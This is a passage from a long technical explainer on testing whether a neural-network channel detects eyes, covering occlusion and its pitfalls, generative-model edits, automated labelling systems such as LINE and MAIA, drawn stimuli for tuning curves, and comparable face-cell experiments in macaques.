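Zhou and colleagues took the opposite approach in their test of bedrooms, removing everything the network didn't need to recognize the scene. In one version, a program divided each photograph into segments along the edges visible in it. In the other, they used outlines that people had drawn around the objects in SUN, a database of scene photographs, which let them count how often each kind of object remained. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores, paintings in 81% of art galleries and carousels in 75% of amusement parks.

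To avoid leaving hard-edged holes, they also edited the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixels themselves, a computer graphics technique that lets a filled region blend into its surroundings.

An experimenter could apply the same procedure to one channel, repeatedly removing the segment whose loss lowers the channel's score least and stopping before the score falls below, say, half its original value. The result is a reduced image that is enough to keep the channel active, but it can leave out other parts of the photograph that would also be enough. If either eye is enough, the procedure will remove one with little effect on the score and keep the other, making it look as if only one eye mattered. Repeating the procedure with the remaining eye removed from the start would show that the other eye is also enough.

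To estimate a channel's receptive field, Zhou and colleagues took the images that produced its strongest responses, out of 200,000, and made an occlusion map for each. They centred each map on the position of the channel's strongest response, then averaged the maps. Averaging blurs out the content of individual images and leaves the area the channel generally depends on.

In pool5 of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, this area was about 70 pixels wide on average, with a spread of 21.6 pixels. Channels in one layer can therefore differ considerably in how much of a face they cover, so anyone testing a particular channel should measure that channel's field. The map for each picture is also worth keeping, because the averaged map can't show whether the channel followed the eyes from one picture to the next.

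### What a patch adds to the picture

A patch can excite a channel even when it hides nothing of interest, because it can create an edge. On a row of pixels from a stretch of even skin, 6 6 6 6 6 6 6 6 6, a filter with weights 1, 0, −1 gives zero everywhere. If a grey patch with the value 3 covers the middle three pixels, the row becomes 6 6 6 3 3 3 6 6 6 and the outputs after the ReLU are 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0.

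Zeiler and Fergus used grey to cover parts of an image, while Zhou and colleagues used random patches. Grey has an advantage in networks that, like Zeiler and Fergus's, subtract the average training image from every input. A patch with the average colour becomes zeros, so the first-layer filters output only their biases inside it, although its borders still produce edges. Other fills have different side effects, some of which are particularly bad for testing an eye channel.

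| Fill | What replaces the eye | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A dark square in a light surround | The response stays high because the patch resembles an iris |
| Average grey | A flat square with four edges | The fall partly reflects the flat area or the edges |
| Random noise | Fine texture with many small edges | The noise excites other channels and disturbs this one |
| Blur | A soft dark spot | A coarse version of the eye is still there |
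| Skin copied from the cheek | Plausible skin with a faint seam | The patch also removes the eyelid and the shadow under the brow |

A network's training can also make a fill misleading. Hou and colleagues' retrained network learned to associate coloured noise with a missing face, so covering an eye with that noise could lower the response more than hiding the eye alone would.

Repeating the test with several fills is therefore worthwhile. If the score falls by a similar amount with each, the fill probably isn't responsible. If black lowers the score by 1 and copied skin lowers it by 6, the channel may respond to dark spots, which is worth following up even though it wasn't the original question.

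A patch can also disturb the channel by making the picture unnatural. The network has seen few faces with a flat square in the middle, so its training doesn't guarantee how the layers before the channel will handle one. In networks like AlexNet, for example, some layers reduce a channel's response when other channels are active at the same position. If the edges of the patch strongly excite those other channels, this lowers the response of nearby detectors whose own input is still mostly visible.

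Putting the same patch on the cheek as a control corrects for some of this, but a patch has less influence the farther it is from the centre of the receptive field. Luo and colleagues found that this influence follows a bell-shaped curve. If the curve's standard deviation were 20 pixels, a region 20 pixels from the centre would have 61% of the influence of one at the centre, and a region 40 pixels away would have 14%.

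When the strongest position in the activation map is centred on the eyes, covering the chin will have little effect even if the channel's weights favour chins and eyes equally, because the chin is farther from the centre of the receptive field. Comparing the two will therefore exaggerate the importance of eyes. The control patch should be about as far from the centre of the field as the eye patch. There is rarely one perfect place for it, so the experimenter can use several and report the range of results.

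### Two eyes that back each other up

Occlusion can also miss a feature when the picture contains it twice. Suppose a channel's maximum activation on a portrait is 8.0. Covering one eye lowers it to 7.6, a 5% loss that would hardly stand out from the cheeks on an occlusion map, but covering both eyes lowers it to 2.5, a 69% loss.

A channel that simply detects eyes can easily produce this pattern. In the invented map below, one position responds to each eye, a third responds weakly to something else, and all others are zero.

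| Covered | Left-eye position | Right-eye position | Other position | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Left eye | 0 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Right eye | 8.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Both eyes | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Covering the left eye moves the maximum to the right eye, so the fall of 0.4 measures the difference between the channel's responses to the two eyes, not how much the channel depends on eyes. Covering only the right eye doesn't change the maximum. An experimenter who covered one eye at a time could easily conclude, wrongly, that the channel doesn't respond to eyes.

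The sum, which Zeiler and Fergus used, avoids the problem because it falls by 44% when the left eye is covered and by 42% when the right eye is covered, and the mean would fall by the same percentages. But neither helps if either eye alone can keep the value at a single position high. The region that a conv5 channel depends on can contain both eyes of a small face. If lower layers have combined them so that one eye gives nearly the same output as two, every number in the map will stay high until both are covered.

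The remedy is to cover both eyes at once with two separate patches, since one wide patch would also hide the bridge of the nose. Two patches of the same size on the cheeks or forehead serve as the control. A factorial design extends this to the nose and mouth by testing every combination of covered and uncovered parts.

Testing every pair of regions is much less practical. With 5,329 patch positions, a single photograph has about 14 million pairs. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which parts might substitute for each other, and will miss any pair they didn't consider. For faces, the obvious candidates are the two eyes, but in a group photograph the channel may also respond to one person's eyes when another's are covered. It is safer to begin with pictures of one person, or to cover everyone's eyes.

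### Removing an object with a generative model

An image-to-image model can remove something from a photograph without covering it with a square. It takes a picture and an instruction and returns an altered picture, so it can close a person's eyes or replace a parked car with empty road. If the result looks natural, hard edges and flat patches are less of a concern.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, used such edits to check labels their system had produced automatically. LINE starts by running 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories through the network. It then lists the channel's five highest-scoring categories and five random ones. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given the list with its scores and generates a new concept. For example, it might generate "red fruit" from "strawberry" and "cherry".

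A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, then generates five pictures of the proposed concept with different viewing angles and lighting. LINE scores the concept by the channel's average response to these pictures and adds it to the list. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE returns the concept with the highest score. For one channel, LINE started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting".

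On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of the channels and other units, and the rest kept a name from the starting list. For a suspected eye channel, the starting labels would probably be several dog breeds, and the language model would have to guess that eyes are the common feature. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE didn't find a feature related to graduation clothes, which they attribute partly to unrelated starting categories. The scoring rule could also lead to a wrong label. A concept wins by exciting the channel strongly, so "Close-up of a Siamese cat" could beat "eye" even if the channel responds only to eyes.

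Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated the labels mainly with CoSy (Concept Synthesis), a 2024 benchmark. CoSy also generates pictures of the labelled concept, then compares the channel's responses to them with its responses to control images. One of its scores, the AUC, is the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the channel more than a random control image does, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other is based on the difference between the average responses. Across six combinations of network and training data, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84, 0.82 and 0.76 for three earlier methods.

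A label can be wrong even when its AUC is high. Suppose a channel labeled "eye" actually responds to skin, and the control images are mostly objects and landscapes. Nearly every generated picture of an eye will contain skin and almost none of the control images will, so the AUC will be close to 1. The AUC could help distinguish an eye detector from a skin detector only if the control images included skin without eyes.

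Zaigrajew and colleagues also acknowledge that neither CoSy score passes all of the sanity checks other researchers published in 2025, and that LINE uses the same image generator as the benchmark. When they gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the earlier methods.

They therefore added a test without generated pictures. A separate model estimated how well the channel's label matched each image in a dataset, and they correlated these estimates with the channel's responses. LINE came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the next best method. Noise in the estimates lowers the correlation even for a good label, but these labels still predict little about how a channel responds across ordinary photographs.

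A more direct test is to remove the object from the photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-to-image model to remove only the labelled object from scene photographs. They tested a ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network than AlexNet, at a stage where each number is the mean of one channel's activation map. Removing a volcano lowered the response of channel 1564 to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for channel 549. Altering or removing a barometer reduced the response of another channel.

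If the rest of each scene stayed the same, the two nearly complete falls rule out a response to the landscape around the volcano or the track under the train, but they don't show which part of each object the channels responded to. The channel labelled "steam train" might respond to the smoke, the wheels or the round front of the engine. Removing a whole person from a photograph would leave the same uncertainty about a face channel, because the eyes, skin and collar would disappear together.

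Zaigrajew and colleagues report that the editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or adds artefacts elsewhere in the picture. When a response doesn't fall as expected, it can be unclear whether the label or the edit is wrong.

### Letting a language model choose the experiments

In LINE, the language model proposes concepts, but the sequence of steps is fixed. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system in which the model also designs the experiments. MAIA uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images. GPT-4V receives a description of the task and a set of functions, and writes short programs that call these functions. It gets back the channel's maximum response to each picture, with the most active regions highlighted, then revises its hypotheses and writes another program.

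MAIA can use one function to find the 15 ImageNet photographs that excite the channel most, another to generate pictures from text, and a third to edit a picture as instructed. If a channel seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can test pictures of a pet and a child wearing bow ties, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. To reduce confirmation bias, it can also use a new instance of GPT-4V, without the hypotheses, to describe the highlighted regions.

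Nobody knows the true function of most real channels, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units whose function they did know. Each was a program that looked for whatever a text named and returned its confidence that it was present. There were units for eyes and for sunglasses. Some units responded to either of two things, such as a hand or an ear, and others responded to one thing only when another was also present, such as a dog with a leash.

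Paid judges saw the true description of a unit next to two candidate labels and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. MILAN, an earlier system introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a description from the image regions where a unit is active and runs no experiments. The judges also preferred MAIA's labels to those of human experts in 53% of comparisons. The experts had labeled a quarter of the units using the same functions as MAIA, and the judges preferred their labels to MILAN's in 83% of comparisons.

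This is reasonable evidence that experiments improve labels, but the percentages aren't accuracy rates, because a judge has to choose one of the two labels even when both are wrong. The artificial units were also easier to label than real channels in one respect, because each responded to something that has a name. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that they couldn't build units for edges, or for the spoke pattern that a flower shares with a bicycle wheel. A unit for a dark disc in a light surround, the main alternative to many eye labels, would probably have been difficult to build for the same reason.

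For real channels, the MAIA study used each label to generate some pictures that should excite the channel and others that should leave it unaffected. In the last stage of ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, the average responses to these two sets were 7.10 and 1.74 for MAIA's labels, compared with 5.41 and 2.04 for MILAN's. The experts' labels, again for a quarter of the channels, gave 7.89 and 1.99. In the first of the four main stages, MAIA's figures were 0.78 and 0.69, so its labels there barely predicted which pictures would excite a channel.

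The quality of the edits limited MAIA. Its editing model had trouble with changes that depended on where objects were in the picture, and with unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. Because requests to remove something often failed, the instructions had GPT-4V request replacements instead. The editing function generated the original picture from text before changing it, so MAIA couldn't use it to edit the photographs that had excited the channel.

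MAIA also sometimes stopped too early. After one generated underwater scene activated a channel more strongly than any photograph had, it gave a label that fitted that single picture. Its instructions may have contributed, because they told GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments. In a necessity test, the informative result is a drop in activation, so a model that followed this rule literally would not update its hypotheses even when removing the eyes eliminated the response.

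Later systems have changed some of this. OpenMAIA (2025) is a version of MAIA based on open-source models, and Zaigrajew and colleagues describe both as complex and harder to interpret than LINE. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that can reuse results from earlier experiments directly in its programs. The prompts in *AnyBottle* (2026) adapt MAIA to models that run locally. They call for one to three generated pictures or edits at a time, stop the experiments after 25 rounds, and provide an editing function that accepts existing images, so edits can start from a real photograph.

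MAIA still sometimes failed with a newer language model. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V, the first run produced no description for about 10 units in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer, and the researchers had to repeat it.

### Checking that only the eyes changed

A generative model used to close a woman's eyes in a photograph may also smooth her skin or move her hairline too slightly for a person to notice. The simplest check is to subtract one picture from the other. If the model changed only her eyes, the difference should be close to zero outside the eye region.

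The experimenter can often repair such an edit by copying only the eye region from the edited picture into the original photograph and blending the border over a few pixels. Every pixel outside the border then matches the original. A seam may remain, so the control image should have one too. For example, the experimenter can use the same model and the same border to replace the woman's eyes with another person's open eyes, which disturbs the picture about as much but leaves eyes in place.

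Many image-to-image models rebuild the whole picture, even the parts they weren't asked to change. To measure this effect, the experimenter can run the photograph through the model with an instruction that should change nothing. If the channel scores 8.0 on the original, 7.2 on the rebuilt picture and 3.1 on the picture with closed eyes, the total drop is 4.9, of which 0.8 comes from rebuilding and 4.1 from closing the eyes.

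Someone who doesn't know the channel scores should also look at the edited pictures and report what they see, to confirm that the feature is gone and that nothing similar has replaced it. Sunglasses, for example, hide the eyes but add two dark shapes in a light surround, so they can't help distinguish an eye channel from one that detects dark discs. Closed eyes are better because they remove the iris and the white while leaving the brow and the shape of the face.

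Other channels in the same layer can also help check whether an edit changed only the eyes. For example, closing someone's eyes should hardly affect the channels in AlexNet's conv5 layer that respond to text and to shoulders. If many unrelated channels change as much as the suspected eye channel, the edit has probably altered more than the eyes. A few related channels may change even when the edit affects only the eyes, so the comparison is most useful with channels that respond to things visible in the picture but far from the face.

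Image generators usually start from random noise, so the same instruction can produce a different picture each time. Making ten versions of each edit shows how much the result depends on that noise. Some versions will fail, and including them understates the effect. If 20 of 100 edits leave the eyes open and the score unchanged, and the other 80 lower the score by 6, the average fall is 4.8. The experimenter has to exclude the failures before looking at the channel scores, because discarding every edit that didn't lower the score would make almost any channel look like an eye detector.

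## Drawn, transformed and rearranged test images

A photographed eye comes with a particular size, colour, sharpness and lighting, and editing the photograph leaves in everything the experimenter doesn't change. A drawing contains only what the experimenter puts in it, so they can make the iris two pixels wider and keep the lids, background and contrast exactly the same, which is hardly possible with a camera.

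### From drawings to a tuning curve

A tuning curve is a plot of a channel's response against one property of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. To make one, the experimenter writes a program that draws a picture from a few numbers. For a dark disc, these could be its radius, position and brightness, and the brightness of the background. The experimenter fixes all of these except the radius, draws discs with radii of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40 pixels, runs the 20 pictures through the network and plots the channel score against the radius. A narrow peak means the channel responds to discs of one size, and a flat, high curve means it responds strongly to discs of all the sizes tested.

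In photographs, a large eye is usually also sharper, with less of the face around it, because the camera was close. In the drawings, only the disc's size changes, but doubling its radius also doubles the length of its edge and quadruples its dark area. The channel may depend on either. The experimenter can check this by drawing thin dark rings with the same outer radii, which keep the outer edge but remove most of the dark area.

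Testing every combination of six properties with ten values each is impractical because it would require a million pictures. Varying two properties at a time and fixing the other four requires only 1,500 pictures (15 pairs × 100 combinations), and each pair gives a 10 by 10 heat map of scores. A heat map can show interactions that two separate curves would miss, such as the highest-scoring radius changing with the contrast.

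The values of the properties held fixed still affect the result. If every disc is too faint to excite the channel, the curve for radius will be flat at zero, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the channel doesn't respond to discs. It's safer to first find a drawing that excites the channel well and then vary its properties one by one.

Recording the channel's value before the ReLU also helps. For 3b:379, the InceptionV1 channel whose strongest images included many clocks, that value averages about −200, so a drawing could raise it by 150 without changing the channel's output.

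### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) uses both natural images and drawings to study ten channels in InceptionV1's layer 3b, including 3b:379, that seem to respond to curves in different orientations. The researchers first measured the effect of orientation with natural images. Each channel's response was roughly bell-shaped around one orientation, and as one channel's response fell, another's rose.

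Photographs aren't labeled with the radius or orientation of their curves, so the researchers then wrote a program that draws curves. They varied orientation and curvature together and plotted each channel's response as a heat map. The best drawings raised a channel's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Those drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the images the researchers had computed to excite the channel.

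The heat maps had a triangular shape because tightly bent curves excited a channel over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did. An arc of length L and radius R turns through L/R radians, so a 30-pixel arc turns through about 29 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels and about 115 degrees if its radius is 15. The tighter arc contains more directions, so some part of it is more likely to run in the direction the channel responds to.

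The channels also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation, not just curves. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A channel responded when either line ran along the tangent of its usual curve, and responded most when both did, which is when the angle looks most like the curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc. The strongest response increased at every step.

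This is a good model for testing an eye channel. The researchers drew the closest alternative they could think of and the stages in between. A channel that responded only to line orientation would not be expected to respond more as the corner became rounder. They acknowledge that they couldn't draw every possible shape, so the channel could still be detecting something they didn't draw.

They also changed the colour of the curves and filled in the shapes. The channels largely ignored these changes, as the photographs had suggested. But the heat maps contained thin streaks where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations, so a single drawing can give a misleading score. Drawing each stimulus several times with tiny shifts and rotations, and reporting the average and spread, would reduce this risk.

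The results agree with those from the photographs that Cammarata sorted by hand. Photographs of curves facing the opposite way gave the most negative values before the ReLU.

A third check uses the weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 builds its curve channels from lines and edges, then used the same ideas to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its curve channels responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. This would be hard to achieve with a badly mistaken idea of what the channels compute. The comparison used drawn curves, though, so it doesn't show whether the two networks would also agree on photographs of fur or text.

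Photographs sometimes correct an interpretation based on drawings. In the next layer, channel 4a:406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with a confusing extra response at two other angles. The photographs that excited it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. *Curve Detectors* concludes that the channel is better understood as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions. The researchers had drawn flat curves, and a tuning curve can't reveal a property that the drawings don't include.

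### High-low frequency detectors

A channel may also detect something that few people would think to draw. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 channels in InceptionV1's layer 3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency, meaning that its brightness changes over short distances.

One of these channels responded to places where texture changes without any boundary between objects, such as the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. It also responded to photographs of the latticework of a microphone and a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. Seen alone, these last photographs could suggest that the channel detects objects in focus, or the boundary between an object and its background.

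The researchers then drew pictures with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the orientation of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each channel responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 channels covered all 360 degrees. The weights also support calling these channels high-low frequency detectors, because each channel gets positive input from fine-texture channels on one side and coarse-texture channels on the other, with negative weights where the two are reversed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports similar channels in AlexNet and two other networks.

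A photographed eye also has fine lashes and brow hairs next to a smooth eyeball and skin, so a suspected eye channel may instead be detecting the border between fine and smooth texture. A picture of hair beside plain skin, with no eye in it, would test this.

### Eye and whisker channels

Olah and colleagues also surveyed the 1,056 channels in InceptionV1's first five layers and sorted them into families. They found eye detectors in both 3a and 3b, and early detectors of small heads in 3b. The eye detectors in 3a form alongside detectors of small circles, and both are built from curve and circle channels in the layer below. So the boundary between eye and circle channels isn't sharp at this depth, and some of the eye channels may well respond strongly to buttons.

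Olah and colleagues describe the families as ad hoc and say that many channels received only a few minutes of attention, whereas the curve family received months of work. Their list is a good place to look for eye channels, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular channel needs more than a dark circle to activate.

They also compared their families with the labels that Network Dissection assigns by overlap score. This method often failed to identify channels that looked like eye or curve detectors, and instead matched them weakly with whole objects, which a layer this early probably can't detect. For example, it matched channel 372 best with cats, but the channel seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left.

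The list of labels presumably did not include whiskers. An automatic method has to give each channel the best label on its list, and most pictures with whiskers show cats.

A mirror image can help separate the two labels. A cat channel should give roughly the same score to a photograph and its mirror image, since both show a cat. A channel for left-pointing whiskers should respond to the whiskers on the other side of the face after the flip. If the photograph shows a cat in profile, with whiskers on one side only, that channel's score should change sharply. The experimenter could then draw a fan of thin lines on a plain background and rotate it. If the score peaked when the lines pointed left, that would show that whisker-like lines are enough to activate the channel, but not whether it detects whiskers specifically or also responds to similar lines, such as windblown grass.

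### Drawings that separate an eye from a dark disc

The closest alternative to a channel detecting eyes is that it responds only to dark discs in a light surround. The table lists comparisons that can help to distinguish these two possibilities, with the predictions for each.

| Comparison | Dark-disc channel | Eye channel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain black disc on white, against a complete eye with a pale iris | Disc higher | Eye higher |
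| Dark disc in a light ring, against a light disc in a dark ring | Large fall | Weak response to both |
| Two discs side by side, against one | Same maximum | Weak response to both |
| Eye with lids and brow upright, against the same drawing upside down | Almost no change | Possibly a fall |
| Closed eye, against the same curved line without lashes or brow | Weak response to both | Closed eye higher, if the channel includes closed eyes |
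| Complete eye, against the same disc and lines rearranged | Almost no change | Complete eye higher |

The first comparison is between contrast and shape. A simple filter with weights 1, −2, 1 and no bias shows why contrast matters so much for the disc. It responds to a dark pixel between two light ones, so on the row 9 9 0 9 9 its outputs are −9, 18, −9. If the surround darkens from 9 to 3, the output at the centre falls from 18 to 6, in proportion to the contrast.

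An eye detector's response will probably also fall as contrast falls, because it depends on weighted sums of brightness. Plotting a channel's response to a drawn eye against contrast therefore wouldn't show whether it detects eyes or just dark discs. But a channel that only detects dark discs shouldn't respond more to a faint disc with eyelids than to a darker disc without them. The experimenter should use discs of the same size and try several contrasts, in case the faint disc is too pale for the channel to respond.

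Reversing the contrast halves the same filter's maximum output instead of reducing it to zero. On the row 0 0 9 0 0, the outputs are 9, −18, 9, because the light pixel produces −18 but the dark pixels beside it each produce 9. A dark-disc channel can therefore respond moderately to a light disc. If the response doesn't fall at all, the channel more likely responds to circular edges regardless of which side is dark. The test provides little evidence about the eye label, since few photographs show eyes with a light iris in a dark surround and an eye channel need not respond to them.

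Two discs side by side test a third possibility, that the channel responds to a pair of eyes or to a whole face. If the channel responds to each disc separately, the maximum stays the same as with one disc. A clear rise in the maximum suggests that the channel combines the two. Both discs have to fit within the 60 to 70 pixels that a typical conv5 position mainly depends on. Two discs one above the other are the control, because they have the same dark area but don't look like a pair of eyes.

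Turning a plain disc upside down changes nothing, apart from small effects of the pixel grid. So if a drawing of an eye activates the channel only half as strongly when inverted, the lids, the brow or their arrangement must affect the activation. If the activation doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because an eye channel might respond equally well to inverted eyes. Inverting a drawing of a whole face also moves the eyes below the nose, so a fall could come from the arrangement of the face.

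Whole networks respond differently to upright and inverted faces. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer to tell faces from objects. The networks were 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate on inverted faces than on upright ones, while inverting objects caused no such drop. The networks also classed 13% to 20% of photographs of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects.

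Zhao and colleagues write that the networks had learned nothing about human faces from ImageNet because all its faces were blurred. But the original photographs contain many visible faces, mostly upright, so earlier training could have contributed to the effect. These results are also for the network's answer, and a single channel inside it could respond equally to upright and inverted faces.

A closed eye contains no disc, so a strong response to one is good evidence against the disc label. The channel may be responding to the curved line of the lid, however, so the comparison includes that line on its own. We would expect both a dark-disc channel and a channel for open eyes to respond weakly to closed eyes, so a weak response does not distinguish between them.

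The last comparison in the table is the most useful because both pictures contain the same strokes, with about the same dark area and line length. In the rearranged picture, the disc stays in place, but the lids curve the wrong way or no longer meet at the corners. If the complete eye activates the channel more strongly across many sizes, line widths and positions, then the channel depends on how the parts fit together.

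### Are drawings too unlike the training images?

ImageNet consists of photographs, and a black disc on a uniform white background is unlike nearly all of them. The layers below the channel may process such a drawing in ways that never occur with photographs. A drawing might therefore activate the channel for reasons unrelated to what the channel does in practice, or a true eye channel might not respond to a drawn eye because the drawing lacks skin texture.

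If a channel ignores every drawing in the set, the experimenter has learned little about eyes, because the drawing style alone could be responsible. If it responds to a drawn eye as strongly as to a photographed one but ignores a rearranged version of the drawing, style can't explain the difference, because both drawings share it. Every set of drawings should therefore include at least one that excites the channel strongly.

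Drawings excited the curve channels far more than the average photograph did, and the orientation results agreed with those from natural images, which is somewhat reassuring. But these channels are only a few layers from the input. A conv5 face channel combines more features, so a drawing is more likely to leave out one that matters.

The experimenter can reduce the gap by turning a photograph of an eye into a drawing in steps: remove the colour, smooth the skin, reduce the picture to a few shades of grey and finally replace it with an outline, recording the channel score each time. A sudden fall at one step shows which property the drawing lacks. The experimenter can also paste the drawn disc, the drawn eye and the rearranged eye into the same photograph of a face, so that most of the picture remains natural.

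### Face cells in macaques

Neuroscientists have asked for decades whether single neurons respond to eyes or to faces. The inferior temporal cortex, an object-vision region on the side of the brain, contains neurons that fire more for faces than for other objects. In macaques, these face cells cluster in several face patches, which researchers can locate with a brain scanner before they insert an electrode.

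Charlie Gross and colleagues reported seven face cells in 1981 and tested them with human and monkey faces, faces without eyes, and cartoons. Such changes reduced the firing rate, but the response disappeared only when the researchers cut a face into small pieces and scrambled them. Together with recordings that Perrett, Rolls and Caan published in 1982, this suggested that the cells respond to whole faces rather than to a single part.

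Scrambling is informative because it rearranges a picture's contents without removing them. A channel that detects eyes should respond about as strongly to a scrambled face as to an intact one, provided no cut runs through an eye. If the pieces are small enough to divide the eyes, an eye channel and a face channel will both stop responding.

Later recordings from the patch farthest back in the region led to a different conclusion. Issa and DiCarlo (2012), in *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces*, studied this posterior lateral patch in two macaques. At most recording sites they measured the combined activity of several neighbouring neurons. Of the 150 sites, 83% met the usual standard for face cells by responding at least twice as strongly to faces as to other pictures.

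To find out which part of the face mattered, Issa and DiCarlo showed small fragments of a monkey's face through a soft-edged window that jumped to a new position every 47 milliseconds. After at least 1,000 positions, they estimated how much each part contributed to the first wave of the response. At 108 of 111 sites, the most important region was in the upper quadrant of the image on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, which contained one of the eyes.

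An eye has more local contrast than a cheek, which could have explained the result. So they repeated the mapping with a cartoon-like version of the face, one with equalized local contrast, and one with light and dark reversed. The eye region remained the most important in all three, although the responses were weaker. This is evidence against a simple preference for dark spots, but each version was tried at only six to eight sites.

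Issa and DiCarlo then cut the two eyes, the nose, the mouth and the outline from a photograph of a face and showed all 31 possible combinations. They used photographic parts rather than drawn ones because they didn't know in advance which features would matter. A circle standing for an eye would have left out the brow ridge, the corner where the eye meets the nose, and the detail of the iris and pupil.

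An outline containing only one eye produced almost as strong a response as the complete face. A face missing only that eye produced a very weak early response, although a person would still recognize it as a face. The eye therefore passed both the sufficiency and the necessity test. Because the outline also mattered, "eye-like feature near a curved boundary" would be a more accurate label than "eye".

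Moving the eye within the outline made little difference if the monkey's gaze shifted to compensate. An eye in the middle of the forehead produced about as strong a response as a complete face. When the researchers placed an eye, a nose or a mouth at nine positions, the eye produced the strongest response at 65% of the recording sites, the nose at 25% and the mouth at 10%.

In the first 40 milliseconds, the response to a combination was close to the sum of the responses to its parts, with a correlation of 0.95 after correction for noise. When responses add up, an eye contributes the same amount whatever else is in the picture, so adding it to an outline raises the response by as much as deleting it from a face lowers it. In the next 40 milliseconds, the correlation dropped to 0.59, and the response to the whole face was smaller than the sum of the responses to its parts. From then on, adding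 and deleting an eye could change the response by different amounts.

All these tests of facial parts used the same photograph of one monkey. The results are clear for that face, but the relative importance of the parts might differ for other faces, such as those with paler eyes or deeper brows.

Cells elsewhere in the region depend more on the whole face. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, found that cells in the middle face patch detected different groups of face parts and that their responses also varied with the geometry of the features. Most of their tuning curves were ramps, which rise steadily from one extreme of a feature to the other. The steepness of the ramps depended on whether a whole, upright face was present.

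If a channel's response keeps rising as an experimenter widens a drawn iris across the range found in real faces, the experimenter hasn't found the channel's best stimulus. They should continue with irises wider than any real one until the response levels off or falls.

Contrast between regions could also explain a channel's response. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* cites earlier recordings in which half of the neurons in the middle lateral patch were sensitive to coarse differences in brightness, such as a bright forehead above a darker eye region. A channel with this preference could respond to a light rectangle above a dark one, so the drawings for testing any suspected eye channel should include that pair.

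Other results suggest that neurons in face patches respond mainly to parts. In 2022, *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reported recordings from two patches farther forward, made while monkeys looked at realistic pictures that combined the eyes, mouth, head and body of different individuals. The neurons responded mostly to local features and hardly at all to particular combinations of them. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reported a similar result for objects that people see as faces. The cells responded mainly to parts of the objects, such as dark holes in a leather belt, and these parts didn't have to be arranged like a face.

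The context around a face can matter too. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that cells in the middle lateral patch also responded to parts of photographs where something covered the face. If a channel responds to a person whose face is hidden, that would be a reason to test it with the shoulders or hat alone.

### Strong responses to images that are not faces

A label can also fail because something quite different excites the cell just as much. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, searched for such images with a program that generates pictures, measures how strongly a neuron responds to each, and bases the next set on the pictures that drew the strongest responses. They excluded neurons in the posterior lateral patch because those neurons were already known to respond to single eyes.

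The resulting images excited face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired an average of 64 times per second for its final images and 26 times for human faces. The researchers then asked people whether the images contained a face and, in a separate experiment, how face-like they were from 1 to 5.

| Images | Answered "yes, a face" | Average face rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
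| Faces redrawn in the generator's style | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images generated for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images generated for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces are a good control because the generator can't produce realistic photographs, and its style alone might have kept people from seeing faces. People recognized 84% of the redrawn faces, so style explains only a small part of the low figure for the generated images.

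Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that often accompany faces. Across natural photographs, the cells tended to fire more for images that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44, so testing only photographs would have given good support for the face label. However, the ratings came from people and the cells were in monkeys, and a monkey might see a face where a person doesn't.

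In another experiment, participants had to click on the mouth in each picture. The researchers rejected the idea of asking for an eye because people can interpret any small dark spot as one. The same ambiguity affects reports of seeing eyes in the images that activate a channel most strongly.

### From face cells to channels

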